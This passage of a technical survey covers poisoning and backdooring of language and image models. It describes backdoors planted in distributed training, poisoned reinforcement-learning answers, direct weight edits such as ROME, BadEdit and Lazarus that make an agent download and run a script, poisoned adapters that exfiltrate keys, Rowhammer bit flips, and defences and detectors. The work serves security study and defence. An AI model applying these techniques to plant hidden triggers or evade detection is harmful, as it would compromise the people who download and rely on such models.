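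Ersoy and colleagues then gave the finished model further safety training on good replies to harmful requests. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests. When the attacker had instead added the whole difference at the start of fine-tuning, the same safety training erased the backdoor. The gradually inserted backdoor may have lasted longer because the other stages had time to adapt to the altered one, but the researchers didn't test for the cause.

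The attacker had some advantages. Each stage had only one holder, so the change wasn't diluted by averaging. The attacker also knew which layers the stage would contain, although an attacker without this knowledge could prepare a version for every possible stage. Ersoy and colleagues left defences to future work.

The attack also requires a complete copy of the starting model, which is easy to get when a group fine-tunes a public model but not when it trains a new one from scratch. In Agora, no participant holds all the parameters, so an attacker could not prepare a backdoor in this way without first collecting the other stages.

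### Checking the signals between stages

The robust aggregation rules compare several updates to the same parameters, so they cannot check what one stage sends to the next. One alternative is to have two workers do each calculation and compare the results, but this halves the speed of training. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), also from Pluralis Research, proposed a check that needs less computation. Trusted machines called verifiers sit between the stages, and all activations and activation gradients pass through them.

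Each verifier keeps a running average of what honest workers at a stage normally send:

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · h̄ₜ

Here h̄ₜ is the average of the activations from that stage's workers at step t, and mₜ is the running average. With β = 0.9, each step contributes a tenth of the new value. The verifier uses four measures of how far each worker's activations are from the running average, including the average difference and the share of values with the opposite sign. It does the same for activation gradients, with β = 0.8.

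SENTINEL sets its threshold for suspicion from the recent spread of honest workers' distances. Suppose the middle half of them lie between 1.0 and 1.4, with a median of 1.2. A standard rule flags any distance that differs from the median by more than 1.5 times the width of that range, so here it would flag distances above 1.8 or below 0.6. SENTINEL adjusts the multiple of 1.5 during training to keep false alarms rare. It bans a worker immediately for a distance 100 times over the threshold, or after five smaller violations, but gradually discounts past violations if the worker behaves normally.

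A false activation also distorts what later stages calculate from it, so a simple check might flag honest workers. When a verifier flags a worker, it therefore signals later verifiers to ignore anomalies in that batch. During the backward pass, the verifiers replace the affected gradients with running averages of the gradients, and training continues.

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested seven kinds of attack:

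- sending a constant, such as all zeros, without doing the calculation
- sending random numbers
- multiplying the correct values by some factor
- flipping the signs of some values
- adding noise
- resending old values
- sending "invisible noise", which stays within the normal spread of values, as in *A Little Is Enough*

The main experiments trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on 128 workers, with 16 stages and eight workers per stage. In the affected stages, two of the eight workers were malicious. The table gives the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it wasn't trained on. Without an attack, the loss was 3.82, so the model typically gave the correct next token (a word or part of one) a probability of about 2%. A loss of 7.68 corresponds to about 0.05%.

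| Attack | Attackers caught | Loss without SENTINEL | Loss with SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations: all zeros | 100% | 11.76 | 3.81 |
| Activations: values from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 7.68 | 3.84 |
| Activations: invisible noise | 100% | 7.68 | 3.83 |
| Activations: all signs reversed | 100% | 4.11 | 3.82 |
| Gradients: values from 100 steps earlier | 100% | 10.16 | 3.83 |
| Gradients: invisible noise | 79% | 4.18 | 3.94 |
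| Gradients: all signs reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Gradients: 1% of signs flipped | 0% | 3.98 | 3.99 |

SENTINEL stopped the attacks that would have ruined the model, but missed every attack that only reversed or flipped the signs of gradients. This is probably because activation gradients average close to zero, so a gradient and its opposite are about equally far from the running average.

Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks small enough to escape detection do little harm. The sign attacks raised the loss by 0.07 to 0.17, much less than the other attacks did. But when the researchers repeated two other tests with different random seeds, the loss varied by less than 0.01, so the sign attacks probably did cause the increases. An increase of 0.17 reduces the typical probability of the correct token by about a sixth.

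Their theorem supports the same argument. If most workers at each stage are honest and the threshold is fixed, training settles near a point where the gradient is zero, at a distance proportional to the threshold. As with the convergence proofs for robust aggregation, this doesn't guarantee a good model.

Larger tests gave mixed results. With 256 workers, SENTINEL caught only 26% of the attackers who added noise to activations. With a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 64 workers, it caught no attackers of this kind. In a test of the same model with old activations, most of the workers it flagged were honest. With the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters and 176 workers, it caught 69% of attackers who used a mix of methods to tamper with activations. The final loss was 3.71, compared with 3.67 without an attack.

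SENTINEL also detected attackers who knew how it worked and tried to shift the running average gradually. Detection remained effective when up to 60% of the attackers acted together, but false alarms increased sharply above that level.

The method assumes that honest participants run the first and last stages, that the verifiers are trustworthy, and that only honest workers take part during a warm-up period, which lasted 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in the main experiments. Dolatabadi and colleagues suggest using trainers, the machines that already carry signals between stages, as verifiers because they are cheap enough for the operator to run. Agora can admit outside trainers as well as outside workers, so an operator who wanted this protection would have to run all the trainers itself.

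An honest majority at every stage is harder to guarantee. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that randomly assigning workers to stages is enough if the total number of malicious workers is at most

dp/2 − p · √((d/2) · ln(p/ε))

where p is the number of stages, d is the number of workers per stage, and ε is the accepted risk of failure. For 16 stages of 16 workers and a 5% risk, the limit is 19 malicious workers out of 256, or about 7%. The experiment with 256 workers had six attackers out of 16 in the affected stages, or 37.5%, but the researchers set that ratio themselves instead of leaving it to chance. The formula is cautious, and random assignment may well work with more attackers than it allows.

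SENTINEL is not designed to stop backdoors, which Dolatabadi and colleagues list as a separate threat. The attack by Ersoy and colleagues would be difficult for this kind of check to detect, because the attacker's stage calculates correctly with altered parameters, and those parameters change slowly. A running average has to follow slow changes, since honest activations also shift as the model learns. If the attacker is the stage's only holder, as in that experiment, the running average consists entirely of the attacker's own activations.

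### Poisoned answers in reinforcement learning

Participants in distributed training sometimes exchange text instead of parameters or gradients. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Producing the answers takes much of the computation, and it is easy to divide among machines because the answers are only text. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, studied systems in which participants exchange answers and each trains its own copy of the model on all of them.

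A malicious participant in such a system sends neither parameters nor updates. The answers are training examples, so this is data poisoning even though the training is distributed. (Some systems also exchange gradients, which would allow model poisoning as well.)

The attack exploits a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, GRPO collects a group of answers and compares each answer's reward, r, with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the group's rewards:

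advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Training then makes every token in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a group has 12 answers to a maths question. Three come from an attacker, all correct, and two of the nine honest answers are also correct. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean is 0.42, the standard deviation is 0.49, and each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.2. If the attacker's answers all begin with "All hail to the thief", training reinforces that phrase as strongly as the correct reasoning after it. The reward function checks the final answer and the format, but not every sentence.

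In the main experiments, one of four participants was malicious, and the models had 1.5 billion parameters. Blagoev and colleagues tested four attacks and two defences. The first defence checks whether each token in an answer is among the 50 that the honest participant's model ranks as most likely at that point. The second uses a separate language model with 14 billion parameters to check each answer, and cancels the reward if that model flags anything as wrong or irrelevant.

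| What the attacker teaches | Result without a defence | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a fixed phrase | Nearly 100% of answers | Stopped | Stopped |
| Treat 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 as 5 | About 90% | Not stopped | Worked until about round 50, then faded |
| Import a code library the attacker may own | Over 50% | Stopped | Stopped |
| Write needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Not stopped | Not stopped |

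The fixed phrase reached nearly 100% success after only about 40 rounds of training. The arithmetic attack did somewhat more harm than its success rate indicates, because Blagoev and colleagues counted other wrong results, such as 2 + 2 = 3, as failed attacks. It probably got past the token check because 5 is already a plausible continuation for a model somewhat uncertain about arithmetic.

The attacker's share matters less if each participant chooses its own questions, because the attacker then supplies every answer in some groups and can include bad ones to increase the advantage of the poisoned answers. When everyone answers the same questions, the attack fails if the attacker's share is very small. Most of the attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters, though generally more slowly.

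Both defences have limitations. The token check works only if all participants have the same model. The judge rejected about a quarter of the correct, honest solutions in one test. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, rejected only 4% of them but accepted 37% of the answers containing the irrelevant phrase. Blagoev and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defences, for example by writing answers that manipulate the judge. Limiting answer length could reduce the harm from long answers.

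Defenders can read what the attacker sends in these attacks, an advantage they lack against a malicious stage holder. In most cases the problem is visible in the text. If all participants have the same model and use software that gives exactly reproducible results, they could also regenerate an answer to confirm that it came from the model. Blagoev and colleagues suggest this check but did not build it.

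### How the experiments compare with real runs

Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, as the largest collaborative training run over the internet, by both model size and computing power. The model was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. 0G Labs (2026), which builds blockchain infrastructure for AI, disputed the record in a press release, saying it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 using technology developed with China Mobile. It promised to retrain the model publicly and release the parameters. Covenant-72B's claim to be the largest run open to anyone is better documented, because Lidin and colleagues published the method, the test results and the model.

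Even the Covenant-72B run was small compared with those of leading companies. The AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449* reports that about 20 participants ran eight GPUs each, or roughly 160 in total. It describes the result as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is a little old-fashioned in 2026. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that earlier internet runs, including one for a model with 40 billion parameters, used about 1,000 times less computing power than centralised training. Covenant-72B used only about 1.7 times as much as the 40-billion-parameter run, based on the rule that training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens.

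The attack experiments used even smaller models. Covenant-72B has more than 50 times as many parameters as the model that Ersoy and colleagues attacked. Its training also split the data among participants, who each held the whole model, so neither that attack nor SENTINEL applies directly to the exchange between them. Pluralis-8B is a closer match because its training split the model into stages, but it has twice as many parameters as the largest model in the SENTINEL tests and 14 times as many as the model used in most of those tests.

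The networks in these experiments also differ from real conditions. Blagoev and colleagues used GPUs joined by a fast data-centre network. Dolatabadi and colleagues came closer in one test, using 128 rented cloud machines that the provider could withdraw at any time, but the researchers still controlled all of them.

Another difference is that the backdoor experiment attacked fine-tuning, whereas Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B used strangers' machines to train new models from scratch. Lidin and colleagues later fine-tuned their model without the open network, so that step was not exposed to a malicious stage holder. Groups that fine-tune a public model across strangers' machines would be more exposed, because anyone can download the starting model and prepare a backdoor in advance.

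## Experiments that alter finished weights

An attacker who can write to a finished model's file doesn't have to outweigh honest participants' updates, and can test each edit on a private copy beforehand. RAND rates the difficulty of such tampering as moderate and its consequences as high. The attacker might get write access through a stolen account, but many experiments assume only that the attacker downloads an open model, alters it and publishes the result.

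### Rank-one editing of a stored fact

A language model has billions of parameters, so an attacker first has to find which ones to change. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to do this for single facts, though its purpose was to understand how models store knowledge, not to attack them.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The experiment added noise to the model's representation of the subject, then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. Over 1,000 statements, the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers had a large effect on the answer at the last token of the subject's name. These blocks multiply their input by one matrix, apply a simple function, and multiply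 the result by a second matrix, W.

Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix as a lookup table. The list of numbers that enters it, k, is a key that stands for the subject. The list that leaves it, Wk, is the value, which holds what the model has stored about that subject. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes the value for one key. It averages the key over 50 short random texts that end with the subject, giving k\*, and searches for a value v\* that makes the model produce the new answer. A single calculation then changes the matrix:

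Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarises the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text so the edit can avoid disturbing them. The change is "rank-one" because it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, however large the matrix is.

The bus model with two parameters shows what C does. Its prediction is w + v·z, so the matrix is (w, v) and the key is (1, z), where z is 1 for trips that contain the odd code. Suppose w is 25 and v is 0, and an attacker wants the model to predict 1,025 minutes for trips with the code. If one ordinary trip in 1,000 contains the code, C⁻¹k\* is (0, 1), so the whole change goes into v and the matrix becomes (25, 1,000). Without C, the formula would split the change equally between w and v, giving (525, 500). The model would still predict 1,025 minutes for trips with the code, but passengers would notice the change because it would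 predict 525 minutes for every other trip.

Keys in a real network overlap more than these do, so an edit can affect related facts. Even so, in a test on 10,000 factual statements, the model edited with ROME gave the desired answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing.

### PoisonGPT

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin used ROME to edit GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it falsely named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. Both worked for Mithril Security, a company developing a tool to prove where models come from. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the h. According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but did not disclose the edit. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril Security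 announced what it had done.

This was a targeted error, since the false answer needed no trigger. ROME edits one matrix, which in GPT-J has about 67 million parameters, or 1% of the model. Huynh and Hardouin compared the original and edited models on ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark, and found that their accuracy differed by only 0.1%. They concluded that benchmarks could hardly detect such an edit.

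That conclusion is probably right, but ToxiGen is weak evidence for it. The benchmark has no history questions, so it would have missed much cruder damage to the model's factual knowledge. Huynh and Hardouin also showed example answers but didn't measure how often the model repeated the falsehood when the question was reworded.

### Backdoors in language models

A backdoor is harder to insert this way than a fact, because the trigger may appear in any sentence and its key changes with the words around it. In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore calculated a separate key and value for each of 15 examples containing the trigger, the meaningless word "tq". They also included the same examples without the trigger, to preserve the model's ordinary answers, and spread the edit over three neighbouring layers. The attacker uses the examples only to calculate the edit, not to fine-tune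 the model.

One of their backdoors made the model label any film review containing "tq" as negative:

| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters changed | 31 million of 1.5 billion | 200 million of 6 billion |
| Time needed | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Attack success rate | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on ordinary reviews, before → after | 86.1% → 86.1% | 92.7% → 92.6% |
| Exact answers on an unrelated reading test, before → after | 44.5% → 44.3% | 55.6% → 55.5% |

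Fine-tuning GPT-2 XL on the same 15 examples did much worse than direct editing. The attack succeeded 74% of the time, and the score on the unrelated reading test fell to 33.4%. Fine-tuning on the full set of 67,349 reviews also reached a success rate of about 99%, but it took more than two hours and still lowered the reading score. Direct editing therefore needed less data and time, and it was harder to notice in ordinary tests.

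GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are old models that mostly complete text, but in November 2026 Microsoft researchers published an attack on a model that operates a computer terminal. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes the method, called Lazarus, which reprograms dormant neurons, which rarely activate in normal use. These neurons contribute almost nothing to ordinary answers, so changing them does little harm to those answers. The attacker changes a neuron's incoming weights so that it responds to the trigger, and its outgoing weights so that it forces a particular token into the output. A few such neurons can together produce a whole command.

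TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft changed ten neurons in the eight-billion-parameter model Nemotron-Terminal-8B and asked it to repair a web server. The model worked normally for three turns. When the server returned a "connection refused" error, the trigger, the model issued a terminal command to download and run an outside script. Microsoft's summary in *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten neurons can be enough.

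Press reports say that Lazarus needs no retraining, but the paper's appendix includes a step that refines the altered neurons by gradient descent. The reports presumably mean that the rest of the model stays fixed. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

### Backdoors in image models

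Hong, Carlini and Kurakin had already built backdoors by hand in image classifiers in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). They found neurons that a network could lose without becoming less accurate and adjusted them to respond to a trigger. They then strengthened the connections from these neurons to the attacker's chosen class, and set thresholds so that ordinary images wouldn't activate the path. The attack success rate stayed above 96% across four datasets and four network designs. Many existing defences failed, partly because they rely on traces left by training on poisoned examples.

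Hong and colleagues' attacker has to study the particular network. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Qi, Xie and colleagues removed this requirement for an attacker who reaches a model already installed on a user's device. This attacker needs to know the model's architecture but not its parameter values.

In subnet replacement, a method from Qi and colleagues, the attacker separately trains a very narrow network to respond strongly to the trigger and hardly at all to other images. The attacker then writes this network over a corresponding part of the victim's model, running through all its layers, and cuts its connections with the rest, except in the last layer, where it connects to the chosen class. The model loses whatever the overwritten neurons used to do, which matters little if each layer has many neurons but more if it has few.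 Qi and colleagues also got the backdoor to respond to physical objects in front of a camera.

Such attacks used to require a specialist. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly*, describes *TrojanMaxxing*, a paper in which researchers at Purdue and Stony Brook universities had two AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, attack five open models that read both images and text. People use several of these models to moderate content. Working from a plain description of the backdoor, the agents inspected the weights, chose which ones to change and designed a trigger that people can't see. Success rates reached 100%, and each backdoor cost less than $30. The smallest edit changed 0.0003% of a model's weights, which would be 6,000 numbers in a model with two billion. Microsoft also credited the coding tool Claude Code with discovering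 most of the Lazarus technique on its own, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*.

### Poisoned adapters and merged models

An attacker can also leave the original file alone and publish something that users add to it. The most common kind of adapter, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), stores a change to each matrix as the product of two thin ones:

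W′ = W + BA

For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, an adapter's matrices B and A might have 16 columns and 16 rows respectively, so the adapter holds about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. ROME's edit has the same form, with a single column and row. Loading a poisoned adapter leaves the original model unchanged, so a checksum on the original still matches, but the combined model behaves as the adapter's publisher intended.

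ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published in October 2026, tested a poisoned model inside a coding agent. The security company poisoned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and connected it to Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool. When a user's message ended with a particular greeting, the model called a tool that downloaded and ran a script, which sent the project's passwords and keys to the researchers. The backdoor worked in all 50 tests with the greeting, and the model chose the right tool in all 50 tests without it.

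ProjectDiscovery poisoned a model through training data rather than by editing its weights directly. It trained a LoRA adapter on 500 ordinary examples and 125 poisoned ones, then merged the adapter into the model. The training took about two and a half hours and cost $8. In a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters, 15 poisoned examples out of 1,500 were enough for success rates between 75% and 98%. For the user, this is still model poisoning, because the attacker controls the published weights and could have changed them in any way.

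The title refers to abliterated models, which have been edited to remove their tendency to refuse requests. The editor finds a direction in the model's internal representations that is associated with refusing and subtracts it from the weights. The demonstration model was not abliterated, but ProjectDiscovery chose the title because abliteration is a popular reason for downloading weights that a stranger has modified.

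Other demonstrations also involved training only a limited set of parameters. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used adapters to plant backdoors in five open models with different architectures. The backdoors activated only on files from the Linux kernel. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a coding model whose creator retrained only the first layer. This made the later layers respond as though the user's instructions had included a request to insert a backdoor for a certain web domain.

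Merging combines several fine-tuned versions of one model without further training. A simple method adds up their differences from the original:

θ = θ₀ + Σᵢ λᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the original model, θᵢ are the fine-tuned versions, and λᵢ are weights chosen by the person who merges them. This is a linear sum like federated averaging, and it has the same weakness. Suppose someone merges four versions of the bus model with a weight of a quarter each, and one of them has v = 1,000. The merged model has v = 250, so the backdoor remains but is weaker. A publisher who expected this could have set v to 4,000, which would leave v = 1,000 after the merge.

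Real attackers don't know which other models a user will merge with theirs or how much weight each will get. *BadMerging* (2024), by Zhang, Chi and colleagues, found that merging image models often disables existing backdoors, because a small merging weight shrinks the backdoor too much. Their attack designs the backdoor to work across a range of merging weights, and a single poisoned contribution was enough to compromise the merged model. It could also affect tasks supplied by other contributors' models.

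### Bit flips in memory

All these attacks change a file, so comparing it with an approved copy could reveal them. Changes to weights in memory bypass such checks because the server has already verified and loaded the file.

The best-known method is Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and reading certain rows of cells very rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows. This can turn a 0 into a 1, or the reverse, in memory the attacker's program has no permission to write to.

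One wrong bit can change a weight enormously because of how computers store numbers. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent, which sets the scale, and ten for the digits. For an ordinary weight smaller than 1, the highest exponent bit is 0. Flipping it multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768. That number is then far larger than anything the layer adds it to.

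In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto showed that Rowhammer works on the memory of a graphics processor, the NVIDIA A6000. They found eight bits they could flip and used them to attack well-known image classifiers trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. A single flip reduced accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing.

The attacker must run programs on the same processor as the victim, which can happen when a cloud provider shares one among several customers. The attacker also has to get the victim's weights into the vulnerable part of memory. NVIDIA recommends turning on error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to repair single flipped bits. Lin and colleagues found that this slowed the A6000 by up to 10% on machine-learning tasks and used about 6% of its memory.

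GPUHammer was an untargeted attack, and an operator would soon notice a model that gets everything wrong. A backdoor requires flipping one particular bit instead of any exponent bit. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025), Li, Meng and colleagues showed that one well-chosen flip can backdoor an image classifier, with attack success rates of up to 99.9% and almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. If an attacker can flip only eight bits, the right one may not be among them. Reloading the approved file reverses the change in both kinds of attack, but it also removes the evidence.

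### Detecting altered weights

Detection is easiest for someone who has the original model. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's shows exactly which weights changed, but someone must still decide whether the changes are malicious. Ordinary fine-tuning changes most weights slightly, whereas Lazarus changes a few groups of weights a lot. Microsoft advises checking a model against its supposed base model before deployment and whenever an update arrives, according to Help Net Security.

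A plain ROME edit should be even easier to recognise, because every row of the difference is a multiple of the same row. But an attacker can hide the edit among thousands of harmless changes by also fine-tuning the model. Adapters are harder to judge this way, since legitimate ones are also low-rank. Comparison with the original is least helpful for models that differ from it by design, such as "abliterated" models. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues counted more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with that word in their names, most of them uploaded by individuals.

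Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents can spot suspicious edits when asked to inspect a model's weights. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, objected in ITPro that Microsoft's article gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He added that catching experimental edits doesn't prove that the method would catch an attacker who designs around it. Papailiopoulos said that no scan can prove a model safe and that reliable detection requires the original weights.

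Without the original, a defender has to look for signs of the backdoor itself. Microsoft released a scanner for this in February 2026. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), the scanner first prompts the model to reproduce text it memorised in training, which may include poisoned examples. It then tests fragments of that text as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output much less random. Approximate versions of the trigger often work too, which makes it easier to find.

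The scanner can be used without knowing anything about the backdoor, but it works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It may also be less suited to detecting direct edits, because an attacker who reprograms a few neurons doesn't have to train the model on many poisoned examples, so there may be little for the scanner to extract.

Older defences for image models did badly against a backdoor designed to stay inactive during inspection. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, which works only after the user has adapted the model to a new task by prompt learning, a lightweight method. Before adaptation, the trigger succeeded 0.1% of the time in one test, the same as in a clean model, and afterwards it succeeded close to 99% of the time. Two well-known detectors, Neural Cleanse and ABS, classified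 all six poisoned models as clean. A third, MNTD, detected the larger models but missed most of the smaller ones.

Planting a backdoor can damage a model enough to reveal the attack. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports that simple methods often left models unfit for use. For instance, the backdoored models were much easier to jailbreak. Even with these crude backdoors, the researchers had difficulty recovering the trigger. Better methods will presumably do less damage, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain simple kinds of model, no efficient test can find a well-made backdoor.

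### Whether fine-tuning removes the change

Many users fine-tune a model after downloading it, which might erase a backdoor by accident. Li and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their edited models on the whole clean training set for the task under attack. In GPT-2 XL, the attack's success rate remained at 100% for film reviews and 99.9% for news articles. In GPT-J, it fell only to 89% and 85%. The trigger word "tq" almost never occurs in clean text, so training on clean examples does little to change the model's response to it.

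Training a model on the opposite behaviour has had mixed results in removing backdoors. Safety training erased the backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues inserted all at once, but not the one they inserted gradually. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites earlier work at Anthropic in which safety training failed to remove backdoors. Anthropic's researchers planted those backdoors by training, so their result doesn't directly measure how long a small edit lasts.

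A more deliberate approach is to plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore it, hoping the unknown one disappears too. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this on models that call software tools. The procedure always removed the malicious backdoor when its trigger was of the same general type as the known one, but it erased only about 36% of backdoors when a model contained up to four. When the researchers already knew one of the backdoors in such a group, unlearning it also disabled 52 of the 60 others. Even where the harmful responses had stopped, the middle layers still showed traces of recognising the trigger. Here too the backdoors came from fine-tuning, and a defender wouldn't know what type of trigger to imitate.

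Harabor and colleagues tried to switch backdoors off without retraining. They added a fixed direction to the internal activations of 16 backdoored models, with up to eight billion parameters, while the models ran. A direction based on a published method for detecting backdoors worked no better than a random one. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would already have found the backdoor.

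Further training can also activate a backdoor. BadBone has no effect until the user customises the model, so a team that tests its download only before adapting it can miss the backdoor. Of the defences that tried to remove the backdoor, CLP suppressed it but left the model too inaccurate to rely on, and D-BR had no effect. The attacker had to guess roughly what task the user would adapt the model for. In one test where the guess was far off, the trigger still worked, but the adapted model did its real task so poorly that the user would have noticed.

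## Tests under the conditions of deployed federated systems

Many of the federated attacks described earlier relied on controlling a large share of the clients, often a fifth, or on taking part in every round of training. An attacker is unlikely to achieve either in a keyboard app with hundreds of millions of users. The remaining threat depends on how many clients an attacker can control and how often the server selects them.

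### How many clients an attacker could control

The turning point in this debate was *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021), which argued that earlier work on untargeted attacks had assumed attackers who could hardly exist. Two of its researchers were at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and two were at Google, which uses federated learning to train models for its Gboard keyboard. Later researchers had to respond to the study. *BadSampler* (2024), for example, took its experimental settings from the ranges the study called practical, and others designed attacks to get around the study's conclusions.

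Shejwalkar and colleagues classify attackers by whether they can change updates or only data, whether they see the current model, and whether they can adapt during training. They consider only two of the eight combinations realistic. One is a data poisoner who corrupts examples once, before training starts, and never sees the model. The other is a model poisoner who has broken into some devices, reads the shared model whenever the server selects one of them, and adapts each update. The other combinations make little sense, for instance because a data poisoner who cannot see the model has nothing to adapt to, and one who can see it has enough access to send false updates instead.

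The study puts the plausible share of malicious clients at up to 0.1% for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. Earlier studies of untargeted attacks had used 20% to 50%. Gboard has about a billion installations, so even 0.01% would be 100,000 phones. At the study's estimate of $25 for a cheap phone, they would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to unlock them, avoid detection and keep the malicious code working as the app changed. A team that could do this might earn more from bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's maker could reach a much larger share of clients, but could probably take over the server too.

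These limits come from surveys and a 2020 workshop at Google, not from a count of compromised phones. They also depend on the operator already keeping fake clients out.

### Accuracy losses at small shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested older attacks and some stronger ones of their own. Their model poisoning attack trains the shared model to increase its loss, then scales the resulting update as far as the aggregation rule allows. The table gives the percentage accuracy when the server simply averages updates. FEMNIST is a set of handwritten characters grouped by writer.

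| Dataset | Clients (selected per round) | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 (50) | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 (25) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 (25) | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

They conclude that even plain averaging is "highly robust" in practice. That is generous, since one malicious client in 10,000 reduced accuracy on Purchase by nine points. The loss on FEMNIST is uncertain because the paper's introduction gives the figures in the table, but its results section gives losses of about two points from model poisoning and about five from data poisoning.

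The choice of measure also favours plain averaging. The study records the model's highest accuracy in any round. This suits an operator who saves every version and releases the best one, but it would miss an attack that ruined the model in the last round. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) argue that security concerns the worst case, and that a single compromised client can do great damage if the server happens to select it near the end of training.

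The small rounds matter even more. With 25 or 50 clients per round and a share of 0.01%, the server would select a malicious client only one to three times in the whole of training. (On CIFAR-10, 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client, so the simulation presumably drew malicious updates at that rate.) Real rounds can be far larger. Gboard's usual target is 6,500 phones per round, according to Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*. At the same share of 0.01%, at least one malicious phone would take part in about 48% of such rounds:

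1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁶⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.48

With plain averaging, any participating phone could send an update large enough to wreck the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that, under plain averaging, model poisoning is more effective when more clients take part in each round. Their finding that a model is protected when compromised clients are rarely selected therefore does not carry over to a system with thousands of clients per round.

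They also considered federations of up to about 100 organisations, such as banks or hospitals, which all take part in every round. In simulations with 50 organisations, data poisoning had almost no effect. They did not test model poisoning in this setting, arguing that an attacker would have to break into a professionally maintained system and stay there, or persuade a member to breach its contract. This argument about incentives may well be right for banks, but the experiments did not test it.

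### Whether simple defences are enough

The study makes a stronger case for simple defences. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, the attacks reduced accuracy by at most about one percentage point at the shares of malicious clients it considers realistic. The loss stayed below one point in most tests even with 1% malicious clients. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy, and norm clipping lost less than five points.

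Norm clipping also takes much less computation. It measures each update once, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round of 5,000 clients. Some complex rules reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. On CIFAR-10 with unevenly distributed data, accuracy was 86.6% with norm clipping, 81.1% with Bulyan and 46.9% with Krum. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore question whether deployed systems need anything more elaborate than clipping. They found that limiting the number of examples each client may use was enough to defend against data poisoning.

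This result does not depend on small rounds, unlike the one for plain averaging. If the server caps every update at the same length, one phone among 6,500 can contribute only a tiny part of the total. But the study covers only untargeted attacks, and backdoors on rare inputs had already succeeded despite clipping when the attacker took part regularly.

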